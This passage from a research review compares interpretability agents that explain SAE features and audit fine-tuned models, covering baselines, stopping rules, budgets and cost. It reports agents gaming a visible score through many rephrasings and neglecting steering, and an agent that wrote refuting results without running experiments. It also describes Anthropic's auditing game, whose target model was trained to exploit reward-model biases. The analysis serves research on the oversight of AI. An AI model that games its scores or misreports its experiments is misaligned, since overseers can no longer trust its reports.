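| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

The one-shot label competes with four refined labels, so a refined label would often come first even if refinement didn't help. If all five were equally good, this would happen 80% of the time if their scores varied independently, and 50% of the time if the scores of the four refined labels always rose and fell together. The results for GPT-4o mini and Gemini lie between these values, and the result for Claude, on 60 features, is only slightly above 80%. All three are therefore compatible with no improvement. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label came first more often than the label from any single round of refinement.

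The ranking is also noisy. For a feature that responds to informal French, two rounds produced almost the same label, "informal French in discussions of technology" in slightly different words. When the agent tested one label, the feature's average activation was 2.53 standard deviations higher on the texts that should have activated it than on the comparison texts, but with the other label it was 0.72 standard deviations lower. Such similar labels should not differ this much, so the difference probably comes from the small sets of test texts.

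The agent also uses the same seven metrics to revise its labels. A fairer test would compare the agent's final label for each feature with the one-shot label on new texts that neither label had influenced.

### Measuring the same agent before and after

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids comparing one label with four by reporting the average score of its agent, DAFI, before and after refinement on the same 100 features of Gemma-2-2B. The score combines the share of texts that activate the feature as the explanation predicts with the share of near misses that correctly leave it inactive.

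| Initial evidence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts from Neuronpedia | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Single words in a short template | 72.7% | 88.5% |

The agent's score improved more when it started with poorer evidence, as one would expect if its experiments fill gaps in the initial results. However, DAFI optimizes for this score and keeps the best version from up to ten rounds, so some of the gain would appear even if each revision only changed the score at random.

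Liu and colleagues also ran SAGE, which scored 78.3%, lower than DAFI scored before any refinement. This suggests that the starting prompt and the scoring rule can matter as much as several rounds of testing. It does not mean that SAGE's experiments were useless, because the two agents had different instructions and SAGE was not designed to reject near misses.

DAFI's lead was larger when it described what a feature promotes in the output. It scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Token Change, which describes an intervention's effect without refining the description. DAFI can raise this score by improving its description, but it can also change the strength, position or prompt of the intervention that produces the evidence. When an agent chooses its own experiments, its final score should come from data it did not choose.

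*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) reports 7.7% higher prediction accuracy than existing methods on SAE features that are hard to interpret. Its agents also explained features that had puzzled the researchers, including one that fires on tokens expressing a parallel between ideas. Testing on hard features makes sense because one-shot labels leave more room for improvement there. But if the researchers chose these features because an earlier label had scored badly, a second one-shot attempt would probably score better too.

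### Why the results differ

| Study | What the agent can measure | What the baseline reads | How the study scores explanations | Model use per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haklay and colleagues | Logit lens, patching and attention on any prompt | The same measurements on ten fixed prompts | Match with a published description | 4.5 rounds, against 1 call |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Activations on its own texts, with optional steering | Top-activating texts | Rank on the seven metrics that guide the agent | 13 calls, against 1 |
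| Han and colleagues | Activations on its own texts | Ten top-activating texts | New sentences and held-out texts | About 796,000 tokens for the agent, as Liu and colleagues measured it |

Differences in the evidence given to the baselines could explain much of the disagreement. Haklay and colleagues' baseline received interventions as well as observations, whereas the SAE baselines received only texts that activated the feature, so they had no examples like "won't" to show the limits of a label. Adding some weakly activating and inactive texts to the one-shot prompt might produce part of the gain without an agent.

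Differences in scoring could also explain why the measured gains vary. Checking whether an explanation matches one of a few published descriptions hides improvements in precision, while a score that resembles the agent's own tests exaggerates them. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent came close to, but did not beat, a one-shot baseline that also read activating texts. They scored explanations by having a language model predict activations from them, which is much like the predictive accuracy measure on which SAGE gained least. However, their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model than GPT-5, so the scoring may not be the reason.

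Memorised answers probably matter less for SAE features, since few have a published explanation that a model could have learned. Agents also could not have memorised findings about Khan and colleagues' small transformers. In that study, two of the four agent models identified fewer tasks when they could not test their hypotheses. But without testing, they also had less evidence and fewer chances to revise, so the drop does not show how much choosing the experiments helped by itself.

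All the comparisons in the table have the same problem, because an agent that chooses its experiments also makes more model calls and usually sees more data. With 13 calls, a one-shot method could write 13 labels and keep the one that scores best on a separate set of texts. None of the three studies gave its baseline this option. More calls alone are probably not enough to improve results, since Haklay and colleagues' agent made many more than its baseline without a clear gain, and in SAEScientist-Bench, agents that tested more candidates did not score higher.

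To separate these effects, a study would need to compare the agent with a baseline that runs the same number of experiments, chosen at random, and makes the same number of attempts at an explanation. The study would then score both on texts that neither had seen. If the agent still did better, the likely reason would be its choice of experiments. No published study of interpretability agents appears to have made this comparison.

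## Budgets, cost and the decision to stop

An agent that chooses its own experiments also needs to recognise when it has run enough. If it stops too soon, it reports a guess, but unnecessary experiments waste money and may lead it to replace a good answer with a worse one.

### Three failures

Suppose a program scores the agent's current hypothesis after every round and hides the score from the agent. Three bad runs with a limit of 20 rounds might look like this.

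| Failure | Rounds used | First correct hypothesis | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | 4 | None | The agent left two rival explanations untested |
| Fixation | 20 | None | Every test after round 3 concerned the same wrong idea |
| Stopping late | 20 | Round 8 | The agent kept revising a correct answer |

All three runs can end in a wrong answer, so final accuracy does not distinguish them. They also need different remedies. A prompt to continue might help the agent that stopped early, but it would not help an agent fixated on a wrong idea and could harm one that is already right.

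*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme case of early stopping. An agent running on Qwen3.7-max wrote a hypothesis and the results that would refute it, then said it was ready for its next instruction. It had worked for four turns, or about 65 seconds, without running an experiment.

An agent can also give up on an idea too early but keep working. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an agent studying TabPFN, a model for tabular data, dropped each of its initial hypotheses after a failed experiment, although the experiments were often too small to detect a real effect. Because it tried its most ambitious idea first, it was left with the weakest one. It then went through ten rounds of review and revision and still finished with more than half of its budget unspent.

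An investigator agent could make the same mistake by relying on a single test sentence. If a feature fires on 60% of the sentences that express its concept, an agent that rejects a label when the feature doesn't fire on one such sentence will reject the correct label 40% of the time. If the agent tests three sentences and rejects the label only when the feature fires on none of them, the risk falls to 0.4³ ≈ 6%.

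Anthropic reports that its investigator agent fixated on early hypotheses. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent similarly kept refining bad hypotheses when it should have started over.

Late stopping is best documented in agents that write software, because automated tests can check the code at any point in the run. *Termination Lag* (2026) measures when an agent's code is already correct and finds that agents solve problems early but keep working afterward. It also cites work by Kim and colleagues in which later edits broke a correct fix. Similarly, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent sometimes made a correct explanation worse by refining it.

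### Rules for ending a run

| Rule | Who ends the run | Example | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | The agent | Haklay and colleagues' agent, which stops when it gives a final hypothesis and requests no more calls | All three |
| Turn limit | A program, if the agent has not finished | 24 turns in a study of context compression | Early stopping and fixation, and it can cut off useful work |
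| Token quota with prompts to continue | A program | 25,000 tokens in *AuditBench* | Fixation and late stopping |
| Reminder of the remaining budget | The agent, or a program at the limit | Queries and turns left, shown after every message | Depends on how the agent responds to the number |

Designers often combine these rules. Tan and colleagues, for example, let their agents stop freely within an hour.

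Agents that choose when to stop can finish in few rounds. The agent in *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) searches stored information and checks after each round whether it has enough to answer. Its limit is 20 rounds, but on three benchmarks at least 82.8% of its searches ended within five. The researchers had trained this agent for the task, and the length of a run does not show whether the agent was right to stop.

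Agents without such training may not act on their own judgement. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied tool-using agents that kept making calls after judging the previous replies useless. Neither permission to stop nor a stated budget made them stop after a run of useless replies, though an explicit stopping rule may have helped two of the models. Agents given a budget stopped closer to the deadline in most of the tests, although the results for Qwen3-32B were mixed. A budget reminder might therefore prevent an agent from stopping early but encourage one that already has the answer to use up its remaining calls.

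Using more tool calls can be worthwhile. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), an ordinary agent correctly answered at most 30.7% of a set of web-search questions, and raising its budget above 30 calls did not help. It almost never opened the pages it found. A budget-aware agent improved from 29.8% with a budget of three calls to 37.4% with 200. It also had a module that checked its answers and decided whether to stop, so the gain does not come from budget awareness alone.

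A fixed turn limit makes runs easier to compare but can hide when the agent would have stopped on its own. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) varied how much of its history an agent could see. In the condition the paper describes in most detail, seven of ten runs with the full history reached the 24-turn limit, as did eight or nine of ten with a compressed history. Agents with the most compressed history completed 66% of the work and those with the full history completed 83%, partly because the former had to fetch information again. Since the limit ended most runs, the experiment shows how much work agents complete in 24 turns but gives little evidence about when they would choose to stop.

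The quota in *AuditBench* prevents agents from stopping early. Each agent submits ten predictions, so it can keep an early idea on the list while it explores others. The same quota would be risky for an agent that submits one answer, since the agent might replace a correct answer while filling the quota.

A program could also stop the run when new evidence no longer changes the agent's conclusions. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) compared such a rule with fixed limits of one and three rounds, in 40 runs each. The rule used 8.3 model calls on average, compared with 19.5 for the three-round limit. But it stopped 36 runs after the first round because the simulated reply contained nothing new. More than 30% of the claims were still unresolved in 77.5% of runs under the rule and in 85% under the three-round limit. An interpretability agent that requests the same fixed SAE report twice would face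 the same problem, because the second reply adds nothing whether or not the agent's hypothesis is right.

### What extra queries add

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues gave agents different query budgets and asked them to work out how fine-tuning had changed 33 models. Some had learned false facts, and others gave bad advice, expressed a love of cats or played a game with a secret word.

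The researchers first ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across texts at each of the first five token positions. They used the logit lens and a related method, Patchscope, to turn each average difference into a list of tokens. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the difference to its activations, which amplifies whatever the training changed. For a model trained on false baking tips, the tokens included "Culinary", and steering turned its answer to an unrelated request into a cake recipe.

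The agent, which runs on GPT-5, starts with the top 20 tokens from each method at all five positions. It also receives a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 chat prompts, with each answer cut off at 200 characters. It can look up more of these stored results without using its query budget. Each query sends one new prompt to both versions of the model, and new steered answers also count towards the budget.

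The agent has at most 15 turns, and a call the program cannot parse uses one. After every message, the program shows the agent how many queries and turns remain. It also repeatedly prompts the agent to use all its queries to verify its hypothesis.

The comparison agent is a black-box agent that follows the same rules and receives ordinary answers to the 20 prompts, but none of the activation differences. A judge model grades each final description from 1 to 5. For a model trained on false facts, a description must identify the general topic to get a 2 and include specific facts to get a higher grade.

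| Agent | Query budget | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent with the stored readings and no queries did much better than an agent with 50 queries and no readings. Adding five queries to the readings raised roughly three more of the 33 models to a grade of at least 2, and roughly two more to at least 4. In a statistical model fitted to the individual runs, larger query budgets were also associated with higher grades.

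Extra queries did not always help. Minder and colleagues also tested three vision-language models trained on medical, food and satellite images. Given the stored readings and no queries, the agent clearly outperformed the black-box agent given 50 queries. With five queries, it did only about as well as the black-box agents and mostly reported that the training had involved visual instructions. The agents could send only text, so their questions may have produced uninformative answers that led them away from a better first guess, but three models are too few to be sure.

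The advantage of the stored readings also depends on narrow training. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent had an average grade above 2.

Because every configuration included the reminders and the encouragement, the experiment shows how much queries helped agents under pressure to use them, but not when the agents would have stopped without that pressure.

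### Starting again instead of continuing

A larger budget may do little for an agent that is stuck on the wrong idea. Anthropic addressed this by starting many separate investigations and pooling their findings.

Its investigator agent played an auditing game that Anthropic had earlier given to human teams. The target had learned of 52 behaviours that reward models, which score answers during training, supposedly rate highly. Anthropic trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it went on to exploit others. To win, the agent had to find this common cause of the target's odd habits, not just list them. In one transcript, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesise that the target recommends bottled water too often, and then confirmed it.

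Single runs solved the game 13% of the time. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* gives a range of 10% to 13%. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs. According to Wyatt Boyer's reading-group notes on *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, that agent started with ten randomly chosen reports, and a single run took three to eight hours.

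If ten runs each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed in

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

of cases. The pooled result of 42% is well below this. Either the runs tend to fail together, or the final agent often receives a correct report and doesn't recognise it. Choosing among reports is therefore a task of its own, and a tool could support it by attaching the experiments behind each claim.

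Pooling also uses a lot of computation. If the final agent uses as much as one ordinary run, each attempt takes 11 runs, or about 11 / 0.42 ≈ 26 runs for every solved game. Separate runs produce a correct report every 1 / 0.13 ≈ 8 runs, but someone then has to pick it out from about seven wrong ones. In its introduction to the work, Anthropic did not report how one long run with the same total budget would have performed. That comparison would show whether the benefit came from fresh starts or from more computation.

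According to Boyer's notes, the agent in this game seemed to need either the interpretability tools or semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning. It did far worse when the interpretability tools drew on data from all three stages of training. Boyer also noted that agents did not page through long results. A tool could reduce this early stopping within a single call by putting the strongest evidence first and showing how many results remain.

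Both success rates may be inflated, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent and to test it. Anthropic also found that agents had trouble keeping track of their findings over a long investigation, which is less of a problem for human auditors.

### When the agent can see its score

Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent tools for saving notes and one for checking its score. Their project shows how seeing the score may affect what the agent investigates and how long it continues.

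They started from Delphi, a library by the research group EleutherAI that writes one-shot explanations of SAE features. Delphi shows a language model some texts that activate a feature, asks it to describe the pattern, and scores the explanation in two main ways. In detection, a model uses the explanation to predict which sentences activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

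Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features in Gemma-2-2B and found fault with 19. Seven did not capture the right range of texts, and seven others described the input when the feature was about the next token. Two were false and three were hard to read. They then designed the agent's tools to address these faults and offered them through an MCP server.

| Tool | What it does | Fault it addresses |
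|---|---|---|
| `verify_hypothesis` | Tests texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, matched pairs, and attempts to break the explanation | Wrong range |
| `latent_info` | Returns information about the feature, including promoted tokens | Missed effect on the output |
| `steer_generation` | Steers the model at a strength chosen with KL divergence | Missed effect on the output |
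| `score_explanation` | Scores the current explanation | False explanations |
| `remember_insight`, `recall_insights` | Save a finding and retrieve it later | Hard-to-read explanations |

The agent can also sample texts from across the feature's activation range. The agent, Delphi and the scorer ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Human interpretability researchers explained the same 27 features with Neuronpedia's tools.

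| Measure | Agent | Delphi | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80.9% | 85.1% | 58.0% |
| Fuzzing | 76.5% | 78.8% | 58.9% |
| Text embeddings | 87.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| Average of the three | 81.6% | 83.8% | 67.6% |
| Features won | 13 | 13 | 1 |

The post's opening summary compares 58% for humans with 82% and 84% for the automated methods. But 58% is only the humans' detection score, and their average score is 67.6%.

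Even 67.6% probably understates the quality of the human explanations. One, that a feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. For a feature that promotes words about applications, a human explanation describing this effect scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. The scorer seems to apply explanations less accurately when they contain qualifications or describe effects on the output.

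The agent could see this score while it worked. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then tried 45 rephrasings without further experiments, seeking a 2% improvement. It also rarely used steering because steering results did not raise the score, even though steering could have revealed the output features that Delphi missed. As the researchers revised the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's.

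A small improvement after so many attempts may be due to chance. If 45 equally good phrasings had independent scores with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best would score about 2.2 points above the average. An agent that keeps the highest-scoring phrasing would mistake this difference for progress, and it could always try another phrasing. Each attempt also requires the scoring model to judge the test texts again.

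Parkhamchuk and Payne also wrote a simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept whichever scored highest. The script scored higher than both Delphi and the agent, which suggests that a method can raise this score without investigating the feature any better.

To make a visible score less harmful, the tool could limit how often the agent may call it, or return the texts on which the explanation failed instead of a single number. The final evaluation could also use separate texts and include the feature's effect on the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne did not compare runs with and without a visible score, so their evidence that the score caused this behaviour comes from observing the agent.

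The note-saving tools are meant to keep early findings from getting lost in a long run. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that retrieving the notes before writing the final explanation "consistently improved the output", but they give no figures in their post. Notes could also limit the damage from stopping too late if the agent saved every explanation along with the tests that explanation had passed. A program could save these automatically and show the agent the full list before it submits an answer.

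### What a run costs

Parkhamchuk and Payne chose fixed tools over a notebook partly because they expected general-purpose code to cost more. They report a total of $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, but a total doesn't show what the money was spent on, or which part of the interface a designer should change to reduce the cost.

Take an invented agent with a 5,000-token starting prompt. It makes 20 tool calls and then gives its answer. It writes 500 tokens each time, and each tool reply is 2,000 tokens long. A language model has no memory between calls, so the program sends it the whole history every time. Over the 21 model calls, the input is

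21 × 5,000 + 210 × (500 + 2,000) = 630,000 tokens

where 210 is the number of times the model reads an earlier exchange (1 + 2 + … + 20). All the prices in the table are assumptions.

| Item | Amount | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent writes | 10,500 tokens | $5 per million | $0.05 |
| Starting prompt and the agent's earlier text, reread | 210,000 tokens | $1 per million | $0.21 |
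| Tool replies, read and reread | 420,000 tokens | $1 per million | $0.42 |
| GPU for the target model | 15 minutes | $2 per hour | $0.50 |
| Total | | | $1.18 |

In this run, tool output costs eight times as much as the agent's writing, although each agent token is priced higher. A quota that counts only what the agent writes, like the one in *AuditBench*, would cover less than 2% of the tokens. Halving the length of the tools' replies would save $0.21.

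The later rounds are also the most expensive, because the history keeps growing. Stopping after ten tool calls would cut the language-model cost from $0.68 to $0.22, so the second half of the run costs about twice as much as the first. Stopping late is therefore expensive even when it does not make the answer worse.

Many of these costs depend on how the provider charges for repeated text. If text that the model has already processed costs a tenth of the normal input price, the language-model cost for the full run drops to about $0.17. The GPU is then the largest expense. It may be idle for most of the 15 minutes, since a small target model can process a few dozen test sentences in seconds. Several agents could share it, or the tool could run more experiments in each call.

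The balance changes again when the target model generates text. In *AuditBench*, for example, one large batch call can produce 12,800 tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model. A full account would also include the model that writes the inputs and any judge or scorer.

It would also include work done before the run. Minder and colleagues' agent can succeed with no queries, but the researchers first had to choose a steering strength for each of the five token positions. Their search tests ten strengths on one prompt and five on each of two more, with ten sampled texts per strength:

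(10 + 5 + 5) × 10 = 200 texts per position

or 1,000 for each fine-tuned model, all of which a grader has to read. The five-query budget counts none of this. The stored results can serve any number of agents, so the preparation becomes cheaper per run when researchers investigate the same target repeatedly.

### Does the interface change when an agent stops?

We found no experiment that changed only an interpretability agent's interface and measured when the agent stopped, though one may exist. The studies of context compression and budget statements come closest, but their agents worked on tasks other than interpretability.

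Differences in accuracy don't show whether a tool helps an agent stop sooner. An agent with a better tool might find the answer in round 5 instead of round 15 and still continue to round 20. Another agent might stop sooner with the same accuracy. In *AuditBench*, the tools changed the success rate, but the quota determined the length of every run.

To measure the effect, researchers could borrow the approach of *Termination Lag* and test each intermediate hypothesis on texts the agent never sees. For runs that reach a correct hypothesis, they could then calculate

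lag = round in which the agent stops − round in which it is first correct

and check whether the final answer is still correct. For the other runs, they could record how much of the budget was left and how many different hypotheses the agent had tested, which would help to separate early stopping from fixation. The agents would need to stop freely under a generous limit, with the same starting evidence and different tools. Tan and colleagues' 600 investigations already have free stopping and a record of the features each agent tested, so they could provide a first estimate of the lag, though not of how the interface affects it.
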